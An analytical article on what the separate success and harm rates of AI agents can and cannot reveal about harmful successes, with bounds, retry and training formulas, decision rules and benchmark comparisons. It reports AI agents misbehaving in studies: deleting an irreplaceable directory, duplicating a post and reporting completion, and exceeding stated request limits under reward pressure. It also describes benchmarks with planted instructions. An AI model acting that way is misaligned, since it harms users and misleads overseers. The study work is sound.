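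Augustus De Morgan reached the lower limit through the theory of the syllogism. Traditional logic allowed no conclusion from two premises that were each about only "some" members of a group. Heinemann, in *De Morgan and Logic*, describes how De Morgan dropped that rule in 1847 by counting the members. In his example, most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats. Each proportion is more than half, so the two add up to more than 1, and some men must have both. Mueller and Pearl cite an 1859 paper for the example, but it must be older, since George Boole quoted it in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* in 1854 and credited De Morgan with the lower limit. In the same book, Boole derived both limits and extended them to any number of events.

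According to Mueller and Pearl, one reason the bounds are named after Fréchet and not Boole is that Fréchet (1935), in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*, proved that they are the narrowest possible when only the marginal probabilities are known. Wassily Hoeffding's 1940 work dealt with measured quantities instead of yes-or-no events. *Bivariate Distributions with Given Marginals* (Whitt, 1976) credits Hoeffding and a later paper by Fréchet with introducing the joint distributions that minimize or maximize the correlation between two such quantities. The same formula is therefore also called the Boole–Fréchet inequalities and the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

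### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

These bounds are often too weak to give a useful guarantee. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies pipelines of several AI agents and looks for a guaranteed minimum probability that every agent does its part. For m agents, the lower limit is the sum of their reliabilities minus (m − 1), or zero if that is negative. It is zero, a number Bhardwaj and colleagues call "right and useless", whenever the agents' average reliability is at most 1 − 1/m. For example, four agents that are each 75% reliable have a guaranteed minimum of zero.

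Such bounds can also be too wide in finance. In *Generalized Hoeffding-Fréchet functionals and mass transportation*, Rüschendorf (2025) reviews bounds on a bank's total loss when the bank knows the probability distribution of each type of loss but not how the losses are related. In one example with eight identical risks, the total loss that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded could be anywhere from 9 to about 142 units. For eight real operational risks, Rüschendorf finds the range too wide to be usable.

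The lower limit on the joint probability of success and harm is not much help in most cases that matter. It is zero whenever the success rate p and the harm rate q sum to at most 1, meaning that the agent's harmful runs are no more common than its failures. The two rates then cannot establish that the agent ever succeeds and causes harm in the same run. When both rates are near 50%, the upper limit is not much help either. For example, the corrected rates for OpenVLA in *BeSafe-Bench* gave a range of 0 to 41.48%.

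A feature shared by all successes and harms does not necessarily raise the lower limit above zero. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* includes an exercise on this point that can be restated for agents. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs on a very hard task, 14 succeed, 23 cause harm, and in 45 the agent gains administrator access. Even if all the successes and harms occur in those 45 runs, no run has to be both, because the 14 successes and 23 harms can be 37 different runs.

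The objection is much weaker against the upper limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues want a minimum for something good, so a lower limit of zero is no use to them. A reader worried about harmful success usually wants a maximum, which is low when harm is rare. If an agent does harm in one run in 1,000, at most one run in 1,000 is a harmful success, whatever its success rate and however its successes and harms are related. Rüschendorf's bank has no such limit, because its losses can be arbitrarily large.

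For an agent that usually succeeds, assuming independence gives a joint probability only slightly below this maximum. When the harm rate q is lower than the success rate p, the maximum is q and the independence value is pq, so the maximum is 1/p times as large. At a success rate of 90%, it is about 11% higher than the independence value.

Even when the range is narrow in absolute terms, the number of harmful successes can vary widely. With a success rate of 90% and a harm rate of 0.1%, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1%, so a million runs could include anywhere from 0 to 1,000 harmful successes.

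## What high success and low harm can hide

Most people see only some of an agent's runs. Customers receive the finished work, and engineers look into the failures. The harm rate q covers both groups together, but the rate within either group can be quite different. Among successes it is r/p, and among failures it is (q − r)/(1 − p). Dividing the ranges for harmful success and harmful failure by p and 1 − p gives the limits:

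| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate among successes | max(0, p + q − 1)/p | min(1, q/p) |
| Harm rate among failures | max(0, q − p)/(1 − p) | min(1, q/(1 − p)) |

For four pairs of rates, this gives:

| Success rate p | Harm rate q | Harm among successes | Harm among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 to 5.6% | 0 to 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 to 25% | 0 to 100% |
| 0.97 | 0.05 | 2.1% to 5.2% | 0 to 100% |
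| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 6.7% |

The two conditional rates can't both be high, because their weighted average has to equal q:

q = p × (harm rate among successes) + (1 − p) × (harm rate among failures).

At 90% success, each percentage point less harm among the successes means nine points more among the failures.

The rate of harmful success never exceeds q, so a low harm rate rules out frequent harmful success. The two rates constrain the harm rate among failures much less tightly. At 90% success and 5% harm, up to half of the failures could be harmful, which is ten times the overall harm rate.

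Two agents can also change places depending on whether a reader compares r or r/p. On VeriHarm-Bench, Chen and colleagues found harmful success in 53.7% of GPT-5.5-Pro's runs and 56.2% of Claude Opus 5's. Among successes alone, GPT-5.5-Pro had the higher harm rate, 60.2% against 57.7%, because it completed fewer tasks. (The standard errors are about four points, so neither comparison shows which agent is safer.)

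### Keeping only the successful runs

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its systems, and ships only the results that pass its tests. The harm rate among shipped results is r/p. If 90% of 1,000 runs succeed and 5% are harmful, the company ships 900 results, of which between 0 and 50 are harmful. Discarding the failures may remove all the harm, or it may remove none and raise the harm rate from 5% to 5.6%.

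The rise can be much larger when success is rare, as it often is when developers collect training data. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the standard method, in which developers generate many runs, keep the successful ones and train a model to imitate them. For *Marathoner* (2026), the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs, and 40,820 runs that passed every unit test became training data. If Kimi K3 made one attempt per task with each program, about 26% of its runs passed. Suppose 5% of all runs did some harm (an invented figure). Then up to 19.5% of the kept runs could be harmful, and the unit tests would not remove them unless a test checked for the damage.

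The amount of harm among successful runs therefore depends on what the success test checks. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, checked successful runs against written policies. On airline customer-service tasks, the success test compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change usually makes the run fail. There, 1 of 152 successful runs broke a policy when a guardrail was active, and 10 of 189 did without one. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where tool results contain planted instructions, 71 of 570 successful runs included an action that the policy checker would refuse. But in 26 of those 71, the user had asked for that action.

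### Retrying until a run succeeds

Now suppose that a user restarts a failed run until one succeeds. Every attempt begins from the same state with the same p, q and r, and the attempts are independent of each other. Attempt k + 1 takes place only if the first k attempts all failed, which has probability (1 − p)^k. Whether that attempt does harm doesn't depend on the earlier ones, so it adds q(1 − p)^k to the expected number of harmful attempts. Adding up all the attempts gives

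q × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = q/p.

The joint probability r does not appear in this result, even though a success ends the process and harm may be correlated with success. This is because the correlation is within an attempt, and whether that attempt takes place depends only on earlier attempts. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proves the same result for the cost of repeated attempts. In its example, a quarter of attempts succeed, a success costs 4 units and a failure costs 10. The average attempt costs 8.5 units and a success takes four attempts on average, so the expected total is 34. Adding the costs of the expected three failures and one success also gives 34.

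If the user gives up after a fixed number of attempts, the expected numbers of harmful attempts and completed tasks fall by the same factor, so their ratio is still q/p.

The chance that a task involves at least one harmful attempt does depend on r. Safe failures only lead to another attempt, so we can ignore them and look at the first attempt that either succeeds or does harm. An attempt does one or the other with probability p + q − r. If that first attempt is harmful, the task has at least one harm. Otherwise it is a safe success and the process ends with none. The chance of at least one harm is therefore

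q/(p + q − r).

The value of r also determines how harm is divided between the delivered run and the discarded attempts. The delivered run is a success, so it is harmful with probability r/p. The user discards an average of (q − r)/p harmful attempts.

| p | q | r | Chance that the delivered run is harmful | Expected harmful attempts among those discarded | Expected harmful attempts in total | Chance of at least one |
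|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.6% | 0 | 0.056 | 5.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 25% | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% |

In the last two rows, both agents average one harmful attempt per completed task. With r = 0, every failure is harmful and every success is harmless. Half the tasks succeed on the first attempt, without harm, and the other half average two harmful attempts before succeeding. With r = 0.5, every success is harmful and every failure is harmless, so each completed task involves exactly one harmful attempt, the one that is delivered.

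For an agent that usually succeeds, r hardly changes the chance of at least one harm. It matters more if the attempts run in disposable sandboxes, where discarding an attempt also removes its harm. The expected harm that remains is then r/p per task, which for the first agent is from 0 to 0.056. If the attempts act on live systems, all the expected harm remains, q/p per task, and r matters only if harm in delivered work is more or less serious than harm in a discarded attempt.

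When tasks differ in difficulty, q/p (the harm rate divided by the success rate) can give the wrong number of harmful attempts per task. *The Retry Tax* (2026) points out that the mix of unresolved tasks changes as an agent retries. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 20%. Running each task once gives a success rate of 90%. If the harm rate is 5% and all the harm occurs on the hard tasks, 25% of attempts at those tasks are harmful, and each hard task needs two attempts on average. That makes 0.1 harmful attempts per task overall, nearly twice what q/p gives. If all the harm occurs on the easy tasks, the figure is 0.05. The correct calculation takes q/p for each kind of task and then averages over all tasks.

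Retrying may barely help on some tasks. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added four everyday hazards to tasks in simulated apps, such as a message from a contact who asks for something the user doesn't want. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93% of the tasks in one attempt without the hazards, but only 44% in the best of four attempts with all four hazards.

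Real retries may also start from a different state, because a failed attempt can change things before it fails. *RetryBench* (2026) looks at tool calls that time out. The call may never have run, may still be running, or may have finished in a way the agent can't see. A retry completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two. One of the hazards in Lia and Dipta is an error message that doesn't show whether a change took effect, and it made the weaker models fail 34% of the tasks they had otherwise passed.

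Checking whether an action succeeded before retrying it does not always prevent duplicates. In a trace from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a release announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, published the announcement again and reported the task as completed. The first post then went live too. Neither post alone would count as harm, since the user wanted one. The same duplication can happen across runs if a user restarts the whole task without undoing earlier runs, and a harm rate measured on single runs from a clean start will not include it.

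### Training an agent to succeed

Training can favour successful runs without discarding the others. Let each success count 1 + s times as much as a failure, where s is positive. The successes then have a total weight of p(1 + s) and the failures 1 − p, which add up to 1 + sp. The harmful runs have a weight of r(1 + s) + (q − r), or q + sr. The new harm rate is therefore (q + sr)/(1 + sp), and subtracting the old rate q gives the change:

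change in harm rate = s(r − pq)/(1 + sp).

When s is small, the harm rate changes by approximately s(r − pq). Harm becomes more common if r is above pq, its value under independence, and less common if r is below it. As s grows without limit, the new harm rate approaches r/p, the harm rate among successes.

The published rates usually don't determine whether giving successes more weight raises or lowers the harm rate. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, pq is 0.045, and r − pq can be anywhere from −0.045 to +0.005. Giving successes 10% more weight could lower the harm rate to 4.6% or raise it to 5.05%, so the largest possible decrease is nine times the largest possible increase. With a success rate of only 25% and the same harm rate, r − pq ranges from −0.0125 to +0.0375, and the largest possible increase is three times the largest possible decrease. The risk of an increase is therefore greater early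 in training, while the agent still fails most of the time.

r − pq is the covariance between success and harm, and the formula is a special case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. As *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) explains, selection raises the average of any trait that is positively correlated with fitness. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the equation for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. The change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability, plus a term for changes in the trait score of a fixed output. The second term is zero if the same run always gets the same harm score.

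Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After training on hints that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect on its answers by the end of training. The reward rule was always the same, and only the correlation between following the hint and being right differed. The equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes, but they used the model's probabilities before and after each update. So the equation explains past changes but does not forecast a whole training run, because r, p and q all change along the way.

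Task training has both raised and lowered harm rates. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small model on jobs it could do with local computation and a limited number of external requests. The instructions stated the limit, but nothing enforced it, and exceeding it produced more real work and a higher reward. After training on that reward, the share of attempts that broke the stated limits rose from 27.1% to 75.0%, with 48 attempts measured each time. When Shen instead trained the original model with a penalty for any violation, the share fell to 8.3%.

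Every attempt in that comparison met the minimum task goal, both before and after training. If "success" means meeting that goal, p is 1 and r − pq is zero, so the formula would predict no change in harm. Harm rose because the reward also depended on how much work the agent did. The change in harm depends on the covariance between harm and the reward used in training, and a yes-or-no measure of success may be a poor substitute for that reward.

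In Yu's experiment, fine-tuning a model on its own successful AgentDojo runs lowered the share of runs with a policy violation from 37.2% to 30.8% on tasks it had not trained on. We'd expect this if violations were less common among successes than among all runs. However, the evidence for a fall is weak, since it comes from one training run and the 95% interval for the original rate goes down to 31.0%. Removing the successes that contained a violation from the training data brought the share only slightly lower, to an average of 28.8% over three training runs.

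Harm may also be unrelated to the reward. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies rules that don't affect whether a task gets done, such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained only on task outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke such rules in nearly every run. For these rules, r is close to pq, so favouring success doesn't teach the agent to follow them. When nearly every run breaks a rule, q is close to 1 and r is close to p, so r − pq is near zero whatever the rule.

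Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the relevant covariance between success and harm is the one within each task. Suppose an agent does all its harm on easy tasks where it always succeeds. Across all tasks, r is above pq. But since every attempt at an easy task succeeds, a reward for success alone does not favour harmful attempts at that task over harmless ones.

### Inspecting only the failures

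Reviewers who read every failed run and no successful ones find the harmful failures (q − r) but miss the harmful successes (r). Of the two agents at the start, the first would look safe to them because its harms all occur in successful runs, while they would find all of the second agent's harms because those occur in failed runs.

This kind of review can also invalidate the upper limit on r. Suppose reviewers find harm in 10 of the 100 failures, and the company publishes a harm rate of 1% of all runs. Nobody checked the 900 successes, so r could be anything from 0 to 90%, but a reader who takes the published figure for q will conclude that r is at most 1%. If a separate check of all the runs had put q at 5%, subtracting the 1% that were harmful failures would give an r of 4%. The harm rate is an upper limit on r only if the evaluator also looked for harm in successful runs.

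Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, audited 2,518 agent runs, including the successful ones, and found 65 unsafe actions. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Of the 65 unsafe actions, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97%. A keyword scan missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

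Some failures are also hard to recognize. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct on its own. Reviewers who check only runs that end in a visible error would therefore miss some harmful failures.

A language model can review the successful runs instead. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline customer-service runs in which GPT-5 had earned full reward but a judge model had flagged a procedural violation, such as an offer of unauthorized compensation. The flag was right in 30 of them. Because the judge had flagged all 32 runs, we can't tell from them how many violations it missed elsewhere.

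## Deciding whether the unknown joint probability matters

Finding r takes work, and some decisions are the same for every r that the two rates allow. A company deciding whether to use an agent can check whether its decision depends on r by assigning a value to each of the four outcomes.

### The expected value of a run

Let u(success, harm) be the value of a harmful success, u(success, no harm) the value of a safe success, and so on, in dollars or any other unit the company is willing to average. The expected value of a run is each outcome's value times its probability, added up:

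r × u(success, harm) + (p − r) × u(success, no harm) + (q − r) × u(failure, harm) + (1 − p − q + r) × u(failure, no harm).

With p and q fixed, this is a straight line in r. Its slope is

u(success, harm) − u(success, no harm) − u(failure, harm) + u(failure, no harm).

If the totals stay the same, one more harmful success means one fewer safe success, one fewer harmful failure and one more safe failure. In effect, a harm moves from a failed run to a successful one. The slope is therefore the loss from harm in a failed run minus the loss from harm in a successful run. If the two losses are equal, the slope is zero, and p and q are enough to calculate the expected value.

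For the agent with p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, let a success be worth 10 and a safe failure 0. Harm subtracts 100 whether or not the task succeeds, and not using the agent is worth 0. The expected value of using the agent is 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4, whatever r is.

Now suppose that harm in a successful run subtracts 300 from the run's value, because users tend not to notice harm in finished work and the damage spreads. A harmful success is then worth 10 − 300 = −290, the slope is −200, and the expected value is 4 − 200r. The expected value falls from 4 at r = 0 to −6 at r = 0.05, crossing zero at r = 0.02. The agent is therefore worth using only if fewer than 20 of the 50 harms in 1,000 runs occur in successful runs.

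Unequal costs don't always affect the decision. If all the harm occurs when the agent succeeds, the expected value is 9 − 0.05 × (cost of harm in a success), which is negative only when that cost exceeds 180. The table gives other cases for the same agent.

| Situation | Cost of harm in a success | Cost of harm in a failure | Expected value at r = 0 | Expected value at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
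| Harm costs the same everywhere | 100 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Users miss harm in finished work | 300 | 100 | 4 | −6 |
| Undoing the harm also undoes the finished task | 110 | 100 | 4 | 3.5 |
| A sandbox discards failed runs and their harm | 100 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Harm in a failed run is harder to repair | 100 | 300 | −6 | 4 |

In the last case the slope is positive, so the company would prefer a higher r.

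### When the two rates are enough

The condition for a zero slope comes from utility theory. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, Fishburn (1965) observed that most procedures for rating people or products on several criteria rely, often implicitly, on a form of independence between the criteria. A leaderboard relies on it too if it takes an agent's success score and subtracts a fixed penalty for each harm. Fishburn defined this independence through choices between gambles and proved that, when it holds, the value of a combination is the sum of separate values, one for each criterion.

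Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, who draw on a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, call the condition additive independence. Applied to agents, success and harm are additively independent for a decision maker who is indifferent between any two gambles with the same probability of success and the same probability of harm. This is true if and only if the value of a run can be written as

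f(success or failure) + g(harm or no harm).

Additive independence is a property of the decision maker's values, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent's successes and harms are statistically independent. If success and harm are additively independent, p and q are enough to make the decision, even when the agent's successes and harms are strongly correlated.

A theorem in Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) reduces the test to 50–50 gambles. With two yes-or-no outcomes, the decision maker only has to compare an even chance of a harmful success or a safe failure with an even chance of a safe success or a harmful failure. Both gambles give a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of harm. If success adds 10 and harm always subtracts 100, each gamble is worth −45, so the decision maker is indifferent. If harm subtracts 300 when the task succeeds, the first gamble is worth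 −145 and the second is still worth −45.

The joint probability can matter even if success is always good and harm is always bad. Bacchus and Grove give an example in which being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. Each is an improvement whether or not the person has the other. But if health and wealth each have a probability of one half, the expected value is 2 when they are independent and 2.5 when they always occur together. The slope formula gives the same difference of 0.5, because the slope is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2 and the joint probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

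People's preferences often fail the test. Fishburn's chapter in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (Bell, Keeney and Raiffa, 1977) reports an experiment by Delbeke and Fauville with choices such as careers against salaries. Most subjects violated the condition. Fishburn also mentions diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. A similar reversal occurs in the example with a cost of 300, where the company normally prefers success, but if a run is going to do harm, it prefers failure (−100) to success (−290).

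The chapter's main example compares two gambles on income over two years. One pays either $10,000 in both years or $20,000 in both, with equal probability. The other pays $10,000 in one year and $20,000 in the other, in random order. Some people prefer the second because it guarantees one good year. Similarly, a company that mostly wants to avoid runs that cause harm without succeeding would prefer its harms to come with successes. The slope could therefore be positive or negative, and a company has to work out which from its own costs.

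### Checking both ends of the range

The expected value is linear in r, so its lowest and highest values are at the ends of the Fréchet range. The company calculates both and compares them with the value of not using the agent. If the agent is better at both ends, or worse at both ends, the same holds for every r in between, and the company can decide without knowing r.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls this dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. Economists apply the same test to public policies when they know only a range for the policies' effects. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) explains that the data don't determine the choice when the range contains both positive and negative effects.

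The highest and lowest expected values differ by the size of the slope times the width of the range of r, which is 200 × 0.05 = 10 in the example. The break-even r also depends on the value of the alternative. If people could do the company's work at a net value of 3 per task, the agent would have to beat 3 instead of 0, and the break-even r would fall from 0.02 to 0.005. If the alternative is another agent with its own unknown r, the first agent is certain to be better only if its lowest expected value exceeds the other's highest.

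The values are also estimates, and in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) recommends varying both the probabilities and the values to see how the comparison changes. In the example, a company that is unsure whether the loss from unnoticed harm is 120 or 170 doesn't need to decide, because both are below 180. The values don't have to come from a specialist either. Keeney obtained a usable set from a nurse with no scientific training who ordered blood for a hospital and had to weigh shortages against blood that expired unused.

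If the two ends lead to different decisions, the company needs information about how success and harm are related, either from a defensible assumption or from more data. With a break-even point of 0.02, it only needs to know whether more or less than 40% of the harmful runs were successes, not the exact r.

### Choosing when r stays unknown

Sometimes the company has to decide before it can learn more. Manski discusses three rules for this situation. The worst-case rule (maximin) picks the option whose lowest possible value is highest. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible loss, compared with the best choice for the true r, is smallest. The third rule puts a prior on r, a probability distribution expressing the decision maker's beliefs, and picks the option with the highest average value under that prior.

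The table applies these rules to the same agent at two costs of unnoticed harm. Only the mean of each prior matters, because the expected value is linear in r. One prior is uniform from 0 to 0.05, with a mean of 0.025. The other has a mean of 0.045, the value of r under independence.

| | Harm in a success costs 300 | Harm in a success costs 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the two ends | 4 and −6 | 4 and −2 |
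| Worst-case rule | don't use | don't use |
| Minimax regret | don't use (regret 6 if used, 4 if not) | use (regret 2 if used, 4 if not) |
| Even prior | don't use (−1) | use (+1) |
| Prior with mean at independence | don't use (−5) | don't use (−1.4) |

The worst-case rule requires no beliefs about r, and it guarantees that the company won't lose on average by using the agent. But it ignores how much the company might give up by rejecting the agent. If harm in a success costs 181, the rule rejects the agent to avoid an expected loss of at most 0.05 per run, even though the agent might be worth 4. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats Manski's earlier criticism that the rule is unreasonably pessimistic. The rule also may not pick either option. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) points out that it usually ranks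 all choices equally if both options could turn out arbitrarily badly.

The objection that the worst case is too pessimistic is weaker for an agent that usually succeeds. At 90% success, r is 0.05 in the worst case and 0.045 under independence. With a cost of 300, the expected value is −6 in the worst case and −5 under independence. A company would need some reason to expect less harm among successes than among failures before it could call the worst case far-fetched.

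Manski favours minimax regret because it accounts for both possible mistakes, using a harmful agent and rejecting a useful one, and weighs each by its size. With one agent and one alternative of known value, it gives the same answer as calculating the expected value at the midpoint of the range. The midpoint matters only because the rule balances the losses at the two ends.

A company with many similar tasks can also give only some of them to the agent. Under Manski's formula for splitting tasks, the agent gets 40% of them when unnoticed harm causes a loss of 300. The largest regret is then 2.4 per task, compared with 4 for using no agent and 6 for using it on everything. Splitting only works if the harms are small enough to average out, since good results elsewhere would not offset one irreversible disaster in the agent's 40%.

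A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the decision even when the rule does not choose that option. Suppose unnoticed harm costs 220, so that the rule favours using the agent. Now add the option of having people inspect every successful run and undo any harm, at an average cost of 6 per run. This option is worth −2 if r is 0 and 3 if r is 0.05, and its largest regret is 6. It also raises the largest regret of using the agent without inspection from 2 to 5, because inspection is worth 5 more at r = 0.05. Not using the agent still has a largest regret of 4, the lowest of the three, so the rule now rejects the agent, although the company has learned nothing new about it. The rule can also be hard to apply when the decision depends on sample data, and *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* shows that it may then have many solutions.

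A prior lets the company use what it knows. An engineer who has watched the agent may have good reason to think that most of its harm occurs in failed runs. If that engineer expects fewer than 40% of the harms to occur in successful runs, the agent is worth using even at a cost of 300. But the two published rates can never correct this belief. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) makes the general point that data do not update the prior on the part of the problem they cannot determine, so the decision depends on the prior however large the sample is. Two engineers with different priors would still disagree after a million more runs if those runs were reported only as a success rate and a harm rate.

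One response is to use several priors and guard against the worst of them. According to *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026), the best plan made before seeing the data can then differ from the best choice afterwards, an inconsistency that a single prior avoids.

If a company can state and defend its expectations about r, the prior seems the best of the three rules. Otherwise, minimax regret is a reasonable default for harms that money can repair, and the worst-case rule suits harms that it can't. Manski concludes only that when neither option dominates, a decision maker can call a choice reasonable but not optimal.

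### Rules with a threshold

Instead of using expected values, many organizations would set a fixed requirement, such as "allow the agent only if safe success is at least 90%". This rule in effect scores safe success as 1 and the other three outcomes as 0. The slope is then −1, so each percentage point of harmful success lowers the score by 0.01.

The same procedure applies to the range for safe success. The agent passes for certain if the lower end, p − q, is at least 90%. It fails for certain if the upper end, the smaller of p and 1 − q, is below 90%. Otherwise it passes only if r is at most p − 0.9.

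| Success rate p | Harm rate q | Safe success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5% | 92% to 95% | passes for every r |
| 93% | 5% | 88% to 93% | passes if r is at most 3% |
| 90% | 5% | 85% to 90% | passes only if r is 0 |
| 99% | 12% | 87% to 88% | fails for every r |
| 88% | 1% | 87% to 88% | fails for every r |

If success and harm were independent, r would be 4.65% and safe success about 88.4%, so the agent with 93% success would fail. It could pass only if harm were less common among its successes than among all its runs.

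In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a way to handle such undecided cases when authorizing AI systems. The evaluator sets the highest tolerable rate before the test, and the system meets that limit only if the upper bound on its measured rate does not exceed it. If the bound is too high, the claim is "unresolved", which the procedure does not treat as safe. An unresolved claim blocks full deployment when the possible harm is severe or irreversible. Srivastava also uses the Fréchet bounds for safeguards whose failures may be related. Nobody has yet tested whether the procedure leads to better decisions.

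Safe success has a minimum requirement, so the equivalent test compares the lower end of the range with 90%. This again applies the worst-case rule, so it will reject some agents that actually meet the requirement. Fixing the threshold in advance at least prevents a developer from choosing one that the agent happens to pass.

A threshold on safe success also treats a harmless failure as just as bad as a harmful run. An agent with 90% success and no harm exactly meets the 90% requirement, and so does an agent with 95% success and 5% harm if all its harmful runs are successes. If unnoticed harm costs 300, the first agent is worth 9 per run and the second −5.5. A company that cares about this difference also needs a limit on harmful successes, which it can check against the upper end of the range for r.

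## What evaluations that recorded both outcomes show

Some evaluators score every run for both success and harm, and publish enough for a reader to count the harmful successes. The reader can then calculate the range and the independence value from p and q alone, and compare both with the observed r. This comparison shows where in the range r falls for real agents, and how large an error the reader would have made by multiplying the two rates. It can't test the bounds themselves, because the observed r always falls inside them by arithmetic.

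### How the evaluators scored success and harm

*Task Success Is Not Enough* introduced SABench, a set of 201 office tasks, and ran 11 models once on each. Every task contains a trap, such as two emails that both fit the request. After a run, a program replays the agent's changes on a copy of the starting data and checks whether the result meets the goal. Any unauthorized change counts as harm. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about timeouts. Four of the 11 models wrote the reply but also commented on a linked internal ticket. The program scored each of those runs as both a success and a harm.

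Chen and colleagues built VeriHarm-Bench from 200 shell-scripting tasks. For each task, a "proposer" model changed the wording slightly, leaving something vague or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for one specific harm that might follow. A second model then attempted the task. If it didn't both complete the task and cause the harm, the proposer revised the wording and the test, producing at most five versions. Using several pairs of models, Chen and colleagues collected 1,046 tasks that had produced a harmful success and kept the 150 that two judge models rated highest. They then tested four stronger agents that hadn't been used to build the benchmark.

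*AgentS4D* turned 76 workspace tasks into 328 cases, each with misleading content planted in one place, such as a file, a web page or the user's message. Every case was run on 20 combinations of model and agent program, for a total of 6,560 runs. One check examines the file the agent had to deliver, and another looks for predefined signs of unsafe behaviour. In some cases an attempt is enough for a run to count as unsafe, even if the system blocked the action.

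*BeSafe-Bench* covers 13 agents on websites, phones and simulated robots. In its planning tasks, a model looks at a simulated scene, often a home, and chooses a sequence of skills, such as opening a cabinet or wiping a surface. Fixed rules and a GPT-5 judge determine whether the robot finished the task and whether it triggered a hazard.

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tested household robots in simulation, with five attempts at each of 211 tasks. It expressed the safety rules as logical formulas, for example that a stove that is on must eventually be turned off. It reports the share of attempts that succeeded, the share that broke no rule, and the share that did both, which is enough to calculate r.

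In *OSGUARD*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) started with desktop tasks that their agent could already complete. They kept the instructions but changed the surroundings, for example by adding other browsing history that the agent should keep when asked to delete the YouTube history. They ran the agent once on each of 45 modified tasks.

### The range, the independence value and the observed rate

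All figures in this table are percentages of runs.

| Evaluation | Success rate p | Harm rate q | Range for r | Independence value | Observed r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABench, 11 models | 89.2 | 15.2 | 4.4 to 15.2 | 13.6 | 11.4 |
| VeriHarm-Bench, 4 agents | 95.1 | 60.7 | 55.8 to 60.7 | 57.7 | 58.2 |
| *AgentS4D*, 20 combinations | 93.7 | 68.0 | 61.7 to 68.0 | 63.7 | 66.2 |
| *BeSafe-Bench*, GPT-5 planning for a robot | 65.8 | 69.6 | 35.4 to 65.8 | 45.8 | 41.0 |
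| Zhan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 67.8 | 32.7 | 0.5 to 32.7 | 22.2 | 16.1 |
| Zhan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3 | 73.1 | 28.4 to 55.3 | 40.4 | 44.2 |
| Zhan and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | 30.5 | 22.7 | 0 to 22.7 | 6.9 | 14.9 |
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | 100 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 37.8 |

Multiplying the two rates overestimates r in three of these rows and underestimates it in four, so always adjusting the product upwards or always downwards wouldn't fix the errors. On SABench, the product predicts 301 harmful successes in 2,211 runs, and there were 252. In *AgentS4D*, it predicts 4,182, and there were 4,344. The largest relative error is for Gemma, where the product is less than half of the observed rate.

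The midpoint of the range isn't a reliable substitute. Of the 11 models on SABench, it is closer to the observed r than the independence value is for six and further for five.

Multiplying the success and harm rates, which assumes they are independent, always gives a value inside the range, so the error can't exceed the range's width. On VeriHarm-Bench the range is only 4.9 points wide, because few runs failed. For GPT-5 planning for a robot, it is more than 30 points wide, because successes, failures, harmful runs and harmless runs were all common. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's agent completed every task, so every harmful run was also a success and the range is a single value.

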